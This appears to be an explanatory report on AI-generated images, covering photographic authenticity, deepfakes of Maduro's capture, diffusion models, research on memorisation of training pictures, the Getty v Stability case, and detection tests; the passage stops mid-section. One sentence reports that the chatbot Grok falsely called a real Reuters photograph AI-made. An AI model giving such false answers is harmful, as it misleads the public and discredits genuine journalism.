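# AI-Generated Images in Education and the Media: Authenticity, Deception and Misuse

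## What makes an image authentic, and what can go wrong when AI imitates one?

An AI image generator is a program that turns a written request into a picture. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana Pro. These programs learn from training data, a very large collection of captioned pictures that developers gather largely from the internet and social media. A generated image is made entirely by such a program, while an AI-altered image is a real photograph in which an AI system has changed, added or removed something.

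Many AI-generated images are plainly illustrations, and nobody relies on them for facts. Problems arise when people use pictures as records, such as news photographs, microscope images in scientific papers, exhibits in lawsuits, or old snapshots in history lessons. People trust these pictures because of how they were made, and an AI generator can reproduce their appearance without that process.

### The photograph as a trace

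Photographs can persuade people of things that drawings do not. Abell writes in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs* that a person might doubt that the strange animals in old zoologists' drawings ever lived, yet accept from photographs that the Tasmanian tiger, an extinct marsupial, once did. A photograph of a politician at lunch with a known criminal may convince viewers that she is corrupt, but a drawing of the same lunch would not.

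A photograph is usually considered authentic because light from the scene produces it, so the photograph varies with the scene. The philosopher Kendall Walton built a well-known argument on this in 1984, which Cohen and Meskin explain in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* with a simple case. If your ancestor had been smiling instead of frowning, her photograph would have looked different. A careful painted portrait might have changed too, but only if the painter had noticed the smile and chosen to paint it. The camera records what is in front of it, including things the photographer missed.

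Walton concluded that people who look at a photograph literally see the person in it. Cohen and Meskin reject this because seeing a thing, even in a mirror, gives viewers information about where it is in relation to them. A photograph does not, since its image stays the same when its owner carries it from room to room. Cohen and Meskin accept the more modest claim that photographs carry information about how things looked, which is enough for photographs to serve as evidence. *Arrangement and Timing* (2021) notes that some critics also object to the causal account because it leaves the photographer no interesting part in making the picture. The objection is fair about framing and timing, which the photographer chooses, but neither can put a person in front of the lens who was not there.

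Causation explains why photographs deserve trust, and Cohen and Meskin explain why viewers trust them. A viewer sorts a picture into a familiar kind and then trusts it as much as she trusts that kind. Some painted portraits are as faithful as any photograph, but most viewers cannot tell which, so they trust all of them only as much as they trust paintings in general. Birdwatchers do rely on the drawings in bird guides, which have a recognisable style and an established use. This kind of trust depends on the history of a practice and could have turned out differently.

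Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, asked a version of Stable Diffusion for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and got a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. Nobody's beliefs about Lincoln's face shaped the result. The training data included photographs of him, so if he had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the generated image would probably look different too. By Walton's main test, the picture therefore belongs with photographs. Magnus thinks this is wrong but surprisingly hard to rebut. He argues that photographs and generated images differ in the mistakes they involve. When he misspelled the name as "Ehbruham Lynkon", the man in the picture no longer looked much like Lincoln. A photograph can lead a viewer to mix up things that look alike, whereas a generator can also mix up things whose names look or sound alike.

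Another difference matters more when an image is used as evidence. The generated image of Lincoln draws on his general appearance, known from old photographs, but it doesn't record any particular moment of his life, and no real pom-pom was ever in front of a camera. A viewer may learn from a generated image roughly how somebody looked, but not what that person did on a given day.

### Authenticity and truthfulness

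Whether an image is authentic is a different question from whether what it shows is correct. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, content is authentic when it is what it purports to be in its source or the way it came into being, and truthful when it is factually correct. Archivists drew a similar distinction long before image generators existed. InterPARES (2004), a research project on electronic records, separated a record's authenticity from its reliability, which is "its ability to stand for the facts it is about".

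A single news event gave an example of each quality failing alone. On 3 January 2026 US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and at first the public had no pictures of the arrest. Social media users then shared a photograph of an American soldier posing with a prisoner who had a bag over his head, and said the prisoner was Maduro. According to AFP's *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture* (2026), the photograph dated from 2003 and showed the capture of the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein. The photograph is an authentic record of 2003, but the caption is false. Strictly, the caption also presents the picture as something it is not, so it helps to judge the two separately.

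The other picture showed Maduro beside an aircraft, flanked by men in military fatigues. A man in Spain who goes by the name Ian Weber had made it with Nano Banana Pro. Maduro really was in American custody, but no camera had recorded this scene, and its details were wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, pointed out that genuine footage of his arrival in the United States shows him at night, apparently in blue clothing, among people in black jackets, while in the generated image he wears a white shirt and a dark jacket. Anyone who checked only whether the arrest had happened would have accepted the picture as genuine. An analyst at the disinformation watchdog NewsGuard told AFP that such visuals are harder to expose because they "often approximate reality".

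### How a diffusion model builds a picture

Many generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) compares diffusion to a sugar cube dissolving in tea, and the model learns to run that process backwards.

Training starts with a picture from the collection, x₀. The training program picks a step t at random, out of perhaps a thousand, and mixes the picture with random noise ε:

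xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

The number āₜ shrinks as t rises, so the picture goes from slightly grainy at an early step to almost pure static at the last. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise that was added. The program measures the average squared difference between the predicted and true noise, adjusts the network slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with another picture. To predict noise well, the network has to learn regularities in pictures, such as that eyes come in pairs.

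Generation starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the image, the program removes part of the predicted noise, and the cycle repeats until a clean picture remains. Early models needed a thousand steps or more, while later methods need only a few, or even one.

Captions supply the steering. During training the network also receives the caption of each picture, except that now and then the program leaves it blank, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. At generation time the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

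final prediction = (1 + w) · (prediction with the request) − w · (prediction without it)

A larger w gives sharper pictures, though very large values make the results less realistic overall. Some other generators predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. None of these procedures compares the result with an actual scene.

### Two kinds of resemblance

A diffusion model that removed noise perfectly, given a finite set of training pictures, would only reproduce those pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why real models still produce new ones. The convolutional networks they studied work on small patches, so they combine patches from many training pictures, at different sizes and positions, into a mosaic that matches none of the originals.

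An image model can copy its training pictures or invent new ones from the same data, depending on how engineers build the network. In the experiments of *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), every model learned from the same 1,000 portraits in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Some designs produced exact copies of the training portraits, some produced fairly realistic faces that matched none of them, and some produced only blur. One cause of copying was a receptive field that was too large, meaning that the network took in too much of the picture at once, but the size of the receptive field alone did not determine whether a model copied.

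A generated image can resemble its training data in two ways. It can reproduce a particular picture exactly or almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Or it can reproduce the look of a type of picture, such as the grain of a hurried news photograph, the stained cells and scale bar of a microscope slide, or the soft greys and white border of a 1940s snapshot. Weber asked for the second kind of resemblance in a request that read, in translation, "Nicolas Maduro detained by American assault forces. Put granular photo."

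An AI image that reproduces a particular picture takes something from that picture's maker. Cohen and Meskin describe viewers' habit of trusting a picture according to its kind, and an AI image that reproduces the look of a kind exploits that habit. The people who made honest pictures of that kind earned the trust, and a generated image can benefit from it without copying any of their pictures.

### Who is wronged

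Fabricated evidence is a generated or AI-altered image that someone offers as proof of a fact. It wrongs the people who rely on it to make a decision, such as journal reviewers, judges and insurers, and anyone who loses by that decision. After the Caracas raid, a picture circulated that seemed to show the mausoleum of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, in ruins after an American strike. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) cites an analyst who said that someone had used AI to add the destruction to a real photograph from 2013. Colombia's president had repeated the claim that the mausoleum was bombed, and the Chávez foundation responded with a video of the intact building.

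Deceiving viewers wrongs them even if they never act on what they saw. People who believed Weber's picture had a mostly true belief for a bad reason, and some harm came later. The same analyst, Tal Hagin, observed that someone who has seen Maduro in custody in five different outfits may conclude that "it must all be fake", including the real pictures.

Misattribution credits a picture to the wrong maker, source or method, and it usually harms the maker. In July 2025 the Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana photographed a girl trying to get food at a community kitchen in Gaza. *This Photo Was Taken in Gaza in 2025, Not Iraq in 2014* (Greece Fact Check, 2025) reports that many posts presented the picture as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in 2014. The posts denied Hana credit and replaced the girl's story with a false one. Real photographs are also wrongly attributed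 to AI. In March 2026 social media users accused the Canadian broadcaster CBC of running an AI-made picture of two weeping women. The photograph came from Reuters, and according to CEDMO (2026), which tracks disinformation in Europe, the accusation seems to have begun with a false answer from the chatbot Grok.

Imitation of style is a harder case. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Creative Industries* (Khatiwada, Washington et al., 2025) describes the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, whose style many users have asked image generators to imitate. He objects to the use of his art without his consent. Passing off a generated image as a Rutkowski is misattribution. If nobody mentions his name, the complaint is about missing credit, and people disagree about how much credit an artist is owed for a style.

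An AI-generated image can also wrong the person it depicts, separately from deceiving viewers. Khatiwada and colleagues describe how a pornographic fake of the journalist Rana Ayyub damaged her mental health and reached her family. Hyska notes in *The politics of past and future* that such material may aim to titillate or humiliate, and that neither aim requires any viewer to believe it is real. Labelling the image as AI-generated would end the deception but not the harm to the person depicted.

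### Misleading without a lie

A picture can deceive people without any false statement. Hyska explains why using the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between telling and showing. If I tell you that my brother has red hair, you believe it because you trust me, and a sketch of him adds little, since I could have drawn any hair I liked. If I lead you to the window to show you the sunset, you don't need to trust me. Photographs have long worked by showing, so someone who posts a lifelike generated image without comment still lets viewers suppose that they are being shown something. *The ethics of AI-generated imagery in journalism* (Voinea, 2023) calls it deception by omission when a news outlet doesn't disclose that AI made a picture.

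Weber's case is mixed. In an AFP interview published by The Star as *'Never expected this'* (2026), he said he wanted to see whether an account with fewer than 78 followers could make a picture go viral, and that he never meant to present it as the first photograph of the arrest. But he also cropped out the generator's visible mark and posted the image within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement, which suggests he cared little whether viewers would know it was AI-generated. The people who spread it may have been sincere. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, they included the official account of the Portuguese party Chega and a Polish member of the European Parliament, and several online outlets presented the image as real. Weber's later comment that he had made it with AI went almost unnoticed.

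An AI-generated image can mislead people even if no one who made or shared it meant to deceive them. A comic picture of the cartoon character Pikachu running from riot police in Turkey dates from 2025. A year later, an Instagram page called History Reported shared it, and a top comment called it the "photo of the century", according to PetaPixel's *No, This Photo of Pikachu Running Away From the Police Isn’t Real* (2026). Newsrooms can also spread fake images by mistake. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, report that AI-generated images of the war in Iran fooled several international outlets, including their own employer, Deutsche Welle.

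The AI Act defines a deepfake partly by whether content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", and the European Commission states that intent to deceive is not required. The judgement depends on the image's context and its reasonably foreseeable audience, with particular attention to children, the elderly and others who may be more easily deceived.

### Why some people owe more

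The philosopher Regina Rini has suggested that once any apparent photograph might be a fake, viewers can learn from it only by trusting whoever presents it, as they would with spoken testimony. Magnus thinks this goes too far. If the picture is a photograph, viewers must rely on someone's word that it is one, but they can see what it shows for themselves. Even on his view, the presenter's honesty matters a great deal, because most viewers cannot trace a picture's history themselves.

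People have faked photographs since the nineteenth century, and Hyska attributes part of the trust that photographs retained to documentary photographers' own rules, which reward honesty and punish nearly all manipulation beyond cropping and slight colour correction. The codes of the American press photographers' and journalists' associations forbid alterations that distort the truth. Voinea therefore considers it close to fabrication when an outlet publishes a generated image as a news photograph.

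The same reasoning applies to scientists and teachers. Readers of a research paper rely on its figures because few of them will ever repeat the experiment. Pupils, who are often children, have even less chance to check, and they have good reason to believe a teacher who presents an image as a historical photograph.

A person sharing a joke usually speaks to people who expect one. The European Commission accepts that content may not be a deepfake if its foreseeable audience does not expect it to be authentic or truthful, and its examples of harmless material include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. A deepfake that is both creative and informative is treated as informative, so the ordinary duty to label applies. That duty binds only professional users of AI, and it does not make them responsible for what strangers do with a picture beyond the audience they could foresee. Ethically, a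 person sharing a joke owes a little more than that, since it takes no effort to leave the generator's mark in place or to answer plainly when somebody asks whether the picture is real.

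## How closely do generated images copy training pictures, and who gets the credit?

Most generated images match no single training picture, but a few are near-exact copies of one. This memorisation matters for credit because the copy appears without the original's caption, licence or photographer's name. How often it happens depends a good deal on what counts as a copy.

### What counts as a copy

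Researchers who study memorisation in language models can look for a passage repeated word for word. Pictures need a looser test, because saving a photograph in another file format already changes many of its pixel values. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a study that later papers usually cite under the name of its co-author Nicholas Carlini, measured the distance between two pictures a and b, each made up of d colour values:

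distance(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

The distance runs from 0 for identical pictures to 1. Heavy JPEG compression shifts a picture by about 0.02. The researchers counted a generated image as a copy if it lay within 0.15 of a training picture. When they gave Stable Diffusion the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, it produced her Wikipedia portrait at a distance of 0.031. When they asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognizable image of him, but the nearest training pictures were all more than 0.3 away, so it did not count as a copy.

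Comparing whole pictures misses partial copies. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, describes "template verbatims", generated images that keep most of a training picture but change one part. For example, a shop's photograph of a phone case might reappear with a new pattern on the case. To find these copies, a program has to retrieve the likely original, mask the part that varies and compare the rest.

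Later studies mostly use SSCD, a neural network that reduces each picture to a fingerprint and compares the fingerprints, so that cropping or a change of colour does not hide a copy. A score of 1 is a perfect match. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) treats anything above 0.5 as a copy. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) also counts "style copies", which share the overall look of a training picture but show different objects. Its test set of about 1,200 pairs contained about 200 style copies and only about 25 near-exact ones, because near-exact copies are hard to get from modern models. Since papers define a copy differently, their copying rates cannot be compared directly.

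### How researchers search for copies

Stable Diffusion learned from 160 million captioned pictures, and comparing every generated image with all of them would take enormous computing power. Nasr and colleagues therefore started with pictures that appeared repeatedly in the training data, since a model is far more likely to memorise those. They used a model called CLIP to convert each training picture into 512 numbers, and treated pictures with very similar numbers as duplicates. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most repeated pictures as prompts and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all.

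The next step needs no access to the training data. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same request normally gives a different picture each time. If at least 10 of the 500 images generated for a caption are nearly identical, the model is probably reproducing something it has memorised. Many unrelated images looked alike only because they shared a grey background, so the researchers divided each image into 16 tiles and used the largest difference between corresponding tiles. They then checked the flagged images against the training pictures.

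They found 94 copies within the 0.15 limit, and checking the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye brought the reported total to 109, or about one caption in 3,200. Ordinary users will see copies much less often, because the researchers tried only the captions most likely to produce them. But the search will also have missed some copies, because it covered only repeated pictures and near-exact matches. Of the copies they found, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, and 35% of the originals carried an explicit notice restricting their use.

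Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger Google model that the public could not use at the time. It copied 23 of its 1,000 most repeated training pictures. That rate seems far higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is uneven because Stable Diffusion was tested on its 350,000 most repeated pictures. For a fairer comparison, they tried to extract the training pictures that least resembled any others. Stable Diffusion copied none of 10,000, while Imagen copied 3 of 500, all 3 of which appeared only once in its data. Repetition therefore raises the risk of copying but isn't necessary for it.

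In a controlled test, the researchers trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures. A fixed distance limit failed to identify copies here because almost any two pictures of blue sky are close together, so they counted an image as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training picture compared with the next 50 nearest. Among about a million generated images, they found copies of 1,280 different training pictures, roughly 2.5% of the collection.

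*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that these methods all rely on extra resources, such as known captions, a searchable training set or several models trained on different parts of the data. People outside the company that built a generator rarely have any of these.

### Why one caption can bring back one picture

Diffusion models follow a request by exaggerating the difference that it makes to the predicted noise, a technique known as classifier-free guidance. With ε for the predicted noise, c for the request, ∅ for no request and g for 1 + w, the earlier formula reads:

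ε(guided) = ε(∅) + g · ( ε(c) − ε(∅) )

Users of Stable Diffusion commonly set g at around 7.5.

Subtracting the predicted noise from a noisy picture gives an estimate of the finished picture, and the same rule holds for these estimates. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) uses this to trace a copy from the first step to the last.

At the first step the picture is pure noise. Without a request the network has nothing to go on, so its best guess is close to the average of all the training pictures, μ, which is a blur. An ordinary request such as "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of pictures, so the guess is a slightly different blur. A memorised caption gives a very different result. The network has learned the pair of caption and picture so well that its guess is already close to the training picture itself, x*. The guided guess then becomes approximately

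μ + g · ( x* − μ )

Suppose that at one spot the average picture has a brightness of 0.5 and the memorised picture 0.6. With g at 7.5, the guided guess is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, which is brighter than pure white. The real calculation uses a compressed version of the picture, but the arithmetic is the same. The program mixes only a little of each guess into the noisy picture, so the overshoot does no damage, but it does push the picture strongly towards x*.

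At the following steps the prediction made without the request changes as well. It never receives the caption, but it does receive the current picture, in which x* has begun to show, so its guess can also move towards x*. At the last step, the difference between the output and the training picture is

( x̂(c) − x* ) + (g − 1) · ( x̂(c) − x̂(∅) )

where x̂(c) and x̂(∅) are the guesses with and without the request. If both guesses have reached x*, both terms are zero and the output is the copy. The random starting noise hardly affects this, which is why a memorised caption yields near-identical images time after time.

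The proof assumes an idealised network that always makes the best possible prediction. Real networks only approximate this, but measurements on them point the same way. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, build on a finding by Wen and colleagues (2024) that memorised captions produce an unusually large difference between the two predictions. They combined the size of that difference at high noise with its direction at low noise, and tested the result on 500 captions known to trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 219 for version 2.0, and 500 ordinary captions. When set to wrongly flag one ordinary caption in a hundred, the detector caught 93.5% of the memorised captions for version 1.4 and 79.1% for version 2.0. Using four random starts instead of one raised those figures to 98.4% and 89.0%.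 The check needs no finished image, so a company could run it on a request before generating one.

Early steps matter for the same reason. Asthana and Belagiannis cite work by Jain and colleagues (2025) in which turning guidance on only after a certain step stopped the copying. By then the unguided picture had drifted towards something else, and the caption no longer pulled it back to the memorised one.

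### Repeated pictures and repeated markers

Kim and No found another cause in how Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes a request. Its text model, CLIP, has room for 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a request is shorter, the program fills the empty places by repeating the marker that ends the text. CLIP learned during its own training to sum up the whole caption in that marker, so the image network receives a short caption along with dozens of near-copies of its summary. All the memorised captions that researchers had previously reported were shorter than 40 tokens.

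To test this, Kim and No collected 458 captions that reliably reproduced a training picture and blanked out different parts of the text signal. When they blanked the positions of the caption's words, the generated images still resembled the training pictures, with an SSCD score of 0.42. When they blanked the filler instead, the score dropped to 0.07 and the images no longer copied the training pictures.

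Researchers disagree about what this implies for later versions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes almost no exact copies, and many have credited the removal of repeated pictures from its training data. Kim and No credit a new text component that happens to use a neutral filler. Since both changed at once, comparing the two versions cannot show which change reduced copying. Experiments on version 1.4 show that the filler matters there, but it cannot fully explain copying, since Nasr and colleagues found copying in small models that take no text. Webster found that models with de-duplicated training data still produce partial copies.

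### What the remedies achieve

Based on their diagnosis, Kim and No filled the empty places with exclamation marks and blanked the end marker, without retraining the model. Similarity to the model's former output fell to 0.08, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for three earlier remedies. A fourth reached 0.09 but distorted the pictures. These scores show that the output changed a great deal, but they do not measure copying from the training pictures, because Kim and No compared the new images only with the model's old ones.

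Much of the remaining work concerns models trained further on a small set of pictures. Users often do this with a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches an existing generator a new style or character. Websites host hundreds of thousands of them, usually without the pictures they came from. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, split each add-on into components and weaken those that have little in common with the original generator's main directions. They reason that a general style builds on what the generator has already learned, whereas a memorised picture needs something specific to that picture. In one test, they took an add-on that had memorised its pictures and kept only the components that the method would weaken. Copying stayed high, but quality dropped.

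Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, intervene during training instead. For a still of Po, the hero of the film *Kung Fu Panda*, they write a caption for what the model may learn, "a panda doing kung fu", and another for the protected details, such as his shorts. Each caption gives a direction in which training would adjust the network. Writing u for the permitted direction and v for the forbidden one, they apply

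u − λ · ( u·v / ‖v‖² ) · v

and rescale the result to its original size. With λ = 1, nothing of the adjustment points along v any more, and their proof that the model cannot pick up the protected details in a training step depends on this. In practice that setting made training unstable, so they used λ = 0.1, which removes only a tenth of the overlap. The proof therefore does not cover the system they tested, and the case for the method rests on its measured results.

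The table gives average SSCD similarity between generated images and training pictures.

| Test | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on trained on celebrity portraits (Yu and colleagues) | Removing repeated pictures | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| The same portraits | Filtering the finished add-on | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Add-on trained on Pokémon pictures (Yu and colleagues) | Removing repeated pictures | 0.76 | 0.65 |
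| The same Pokémon pictures | Filtering the finished add-on | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| One picture at a time (Kothandaraman and Pytlarz) | Removing the forbidden direction | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 395 video frames | Removing the forbidden direction | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 2,413 video frames | Removing the forbidden direction | 0.62 | 0.22 |

Filtering lowers the add-ons' score to a little over 0.5, about the level at which Kim and No begin to call an image a copy, so many images must still score above it. Filtering works less well on portraits made with SDXL, a newer base model, where the score fell only from 0.84 to 0.68. It has the advantage of needing only the add-on, whereas removing repeated pictures requires the training set.

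In the tests with several frames, Kothandaraman and Pytlarz's "before" figures already include standard remedies. The prompts were the captions used in training, which are the most likely to reproduce a training picture. When the researchers searched for wording that would defeat the method on the 395 frames, similarity was 0.46 without the method and 0.25 with it. The weak result for a single picture makes sense, because a model trained only on that picture has little else to learn.

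Chen and colleagues tried richer captions that vary during training. Their program detects the objects in each picture and adds details to the caption, such as a dog at the top left, so that no picture is tied to one fixed text. They report a copy rate of 2.6 for their model, against 7.4, 5.3 and 3.2 for three existing ones. These figures compare four different models, rather than one model with and without the varied captions, and the researchers counted the copies with their own detector. The new model also matched its requests less well, scoring 23.1 on the usual measure, against 27.8 to 33.2 for the others.

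Remedies for exact copying do not stop generators from reproducing recognisable subjects, as the Obama example suggests. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz give a general argument for this. Suppose that a share α of the training pictures shows a certain character, and that the probability of any kind of picture differs between the model's output and the training data by at most δ. Then at least α − δ of the output shows the character, and the chance of seeing it at least once in N images is at least 1 − (1 − α + δ)ᴺ, which approaches certainty as N grows. The mathematics is right, but the result is only useful if δ is smaller than α. Since δ has to cover every kind of picture, including "pictures that software can recognise as generated", it is probably much larger than α in any actual generator, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. The Obama image is therefore better evidence for their point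 than the theorem.

### What is known about current commercial models

Most of these measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Kim and No note that nobody has systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorisation. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz used Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they trained it further on pictures chosen for their high risk of copying. Their results show that a modern design can memorise after such training, but they are little evidence of how the released model behaves.

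In 2023, Webster extracted training pictures from version 4 of Midjourney, a commercial service. For later closed systems, outsiders lack the captions and pictures that the search methods need. Nasr and colleagues could not publish the copies they extracted from Imagen because its training set was not public. Findings about diffusion models may not apply to generators that build pictures piece by piece.

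As Nasr and colleagues' small models improved, it became easier to tell whether a given picture had been in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their test recognised 7% of the training pictures for the weakest models and nearly all of them for the best. Recognising a training picture is much easier than extracting it, so this result doesn't measure copying, but it is a reason not to assume that better models copy less. As of late 2026, it is reasonable to think that exact copies are rare in ordinary use of the large services, that nobody outside the companies can say how rare, and that small add-on models carry a much higher risk.

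### Getty's watermark

A copied picture normally loses its credit line, but early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added one where it did not belong. The picture agency Getty Images prints its own name or that of its subsidiary, iStock, across its preview pictures. These marks appeared on so many training pictures that the model learned to draw them. The agency's name could then appear on an image that none of its photographers had taken, while the photographers whose work had trained the model went unnamed.

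Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. The High Court judge Joanna Smith (2025) heard the case in June and ruled on 4 November. By then Getty had dropped its claim about training, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025) explains, so the court did not decide whether a company may train on photographs without permission.

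Getty won a small part of its claim over watermarks. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes the infringement as limited to specific instances from early versions of the model, and Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* puts the number of infringing watermarks at one. The judge saw no evidence that any user in the United Kingdom had generated a Getty or iStock watermark, and thought it was impossible to know how many had appeared in real life. She rejected the claim that the marks had harmed Getty's reputation.

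The larger dispute was whether the model itself counts as a copy. Getty argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy into the UK by making Stable Diffusion available there, but the judge disagreed because the trained model does not store the photographs. The memorisation studies are relevant to this question but do not fully answer it. The version that Nasr and colleagues tested had 890 million adjustable numbers and 160 million training pictures, or between five and six numbers per picture. That is too few to store all the pictures, but the model could reproduce about a hundred of them almost exactly, so it held enough information to do so in some form. Nasr and colleagues point out that lawyers and engineers dispute whether such a model "contains" its training data.

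Both Getty and Stability wanted to appeal. Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement* reports that on 16 December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal but refused Stability permission to contest the trade mark finding. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to hold Stability liable for copyright infringement after all.

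Exact copies also raise a problem of credit, even when the original is free to use. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz has a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse it if they credit its maker. Someone who types her name into an image generator and gets the portrait back has no way of knowing that a photographer must be credited, or which one.

### A living artist's name as a request

Users who want pictures in the style of Greg Rutkowski add his name to their prompts. This works so well because of guidance, in which the program takes the change that the name makes to the network's prediction and multiplies it. The result exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures captioned with his name from the rest. If the training data link his name to many paintings, the image can have his light and dragons without copying any one painting.

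Rutkowski and others consider this wrong in itself. Developers took the paintings without asking and used them to build a product that competes with the painter for the same commissions. Customers put the painter's own name in their prompts, and when they post the results with his name attached, anyone searching for his work will also find pictures he never painted. Khatiwada and colleagues would either ban the sale of such images or require credit for the original artist, and would let companies train only on work whose makers have agreed.

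However, artists have always learned by imitation. Apprentices painted in their master's style, students still copy works in museums, and one painter's new style soon spreads to others. Copyright generally protects particular works but not styles, because otherwise the first Impressionist could have stopped others from painting in that style.

This reply is strong against the idea that someone can own a style, but weaker against the other complaints. A student who has copied a master for years usually ends up painting in his own way, and he can imitate only as fast as he can paint, while a generator supplies the imitation to everyone at once. That difference does not make learning from pictures wrong, but it can greatly increase the harm to the artist, and a society may decide to compensate such harm without treating styles as property. Defenders of training also point out that search engines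 copy the web in bulk and few people object, but a search engine sends visitors to the artist's page, whereas an image generated in Rutkowski's manner leads nobody back to him.

The comparison with a student also fails wherever the output is an actual copy. A student who handed in the Lotz portrait as original work would be plagiarizing. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz's distinction between a panda doing kung fu and Po himself shows where imitation can go too far without reproducing a whole picture. The law can protect a character's distinctive features without protecting the general idea. Rutkowski's way of lighting a dragon seems closer to a general idea.

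How much credit is due also depends on whether the sources can be identified. A memorised picture has one maker, even if the user cannot easily find out who it is, but there is no meaningful list of names for an image that draws a little on millions of pictures. When a user has typed an artist's name into the prompt, they can easily label the result "made with AI, in the style of Greg Rutkowski". This is honest towards viewers, but it does not settle the question of consent, because some artists would rather not have their names on such work at all.

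The user may have no better claim to authorship. Khatiwada and colleagues report that a US federal judge denied the computer scientist Stephen Thaler rights in a picture his software had made because it had no human author. They also cite Krzysztof Pelc's view that people will value human work more as generated art becomes common. If he is right, the market will give artists part of what they are asking for, provided buyers know which works are human.

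### Competitions misled in both directions

Two photography prizes show how unreliable that knowledge can be. In 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won the creative category of the open competition at the Sony World Photography Awards with *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician*, a black-and-white portrait of two women that he had made with an AI generator in the style of an old family photograph. He turned the prize down and said he had entered to find out whether competitions were prepared for AI images, which he believes are not photography and should not compete with it. The organisers replied that he had told them about the use of AI before they announced the winners, and that they had understood the work to be a joint product of human and machine. How far he misled them is therefore disputed, but visitors who saw the picture presented as the winner of a photography award had good reason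 to take it for a photograph.

In 2024 the American photographer Miles Astray did the reverse, entering a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. It shows a flamingo on a beach, seemingly headless because it is bending its neck out of sight to scratch its belly. The jury gave it third place, and it won the public vote. Astray then revealed that he had used only a camera, and the organisers disqualified him. He wanted to show that nature and human work could still compete with machines.

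Each picture was credited to the wrong method. Astray's photograph showed a real flamingo, and only the category he entered it in was misleading, while Eldagsen's picture showed two women no camera had ever recorded. Both men disclosed what they had done, unlike people who fake pictures for gain, but other entrants still had a grievance, because someone who had followed the rules of the AI category lost a place to Astray's photograph, at least until it was disqualified.

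Two pictures are too few to show how often juries go wrong, and the judges were choosing the work they liked best and had not been told to check its origin. Neither jury identified the origin by looking, so an organiser who cares about it has to ask for evidence, such as the unprocessed camera file or the successive drafts from the generator.

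## Can people or software spot generated images, and do real photographs lose trust?

The juries of the two photography prizes were choosing the pictures they liked best. When researchers ask people directly whether a picture is a photograph, people do little better than chance in some tests and answer correctly about six times in seven in others. Most of that difference comes from which pictures the researchers showed.

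### Two tests of the same skill

For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) built an online game from 120 pictures of men and women. The photographs came from CC12M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Pavão generated the other images by giving the photographs' captions to version 7 of Midjourney, running each caption several times and keeping the most realistic results. Players saw 20 pictures one at a time and answered "Real" or "AI". Over 233 rounds, 165 people were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 56% of the photographs and 52% of the generated images.

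Players took about seven seconds per picture. Quick answers were close to random, and accuracy rose with viewing time. Difficulty also varied widely between pictures, with 87% of answers correct for the easiest and only 26% for the hardest. Guessing would be right about half the time, so something about the hardest picture must have misled viewers.

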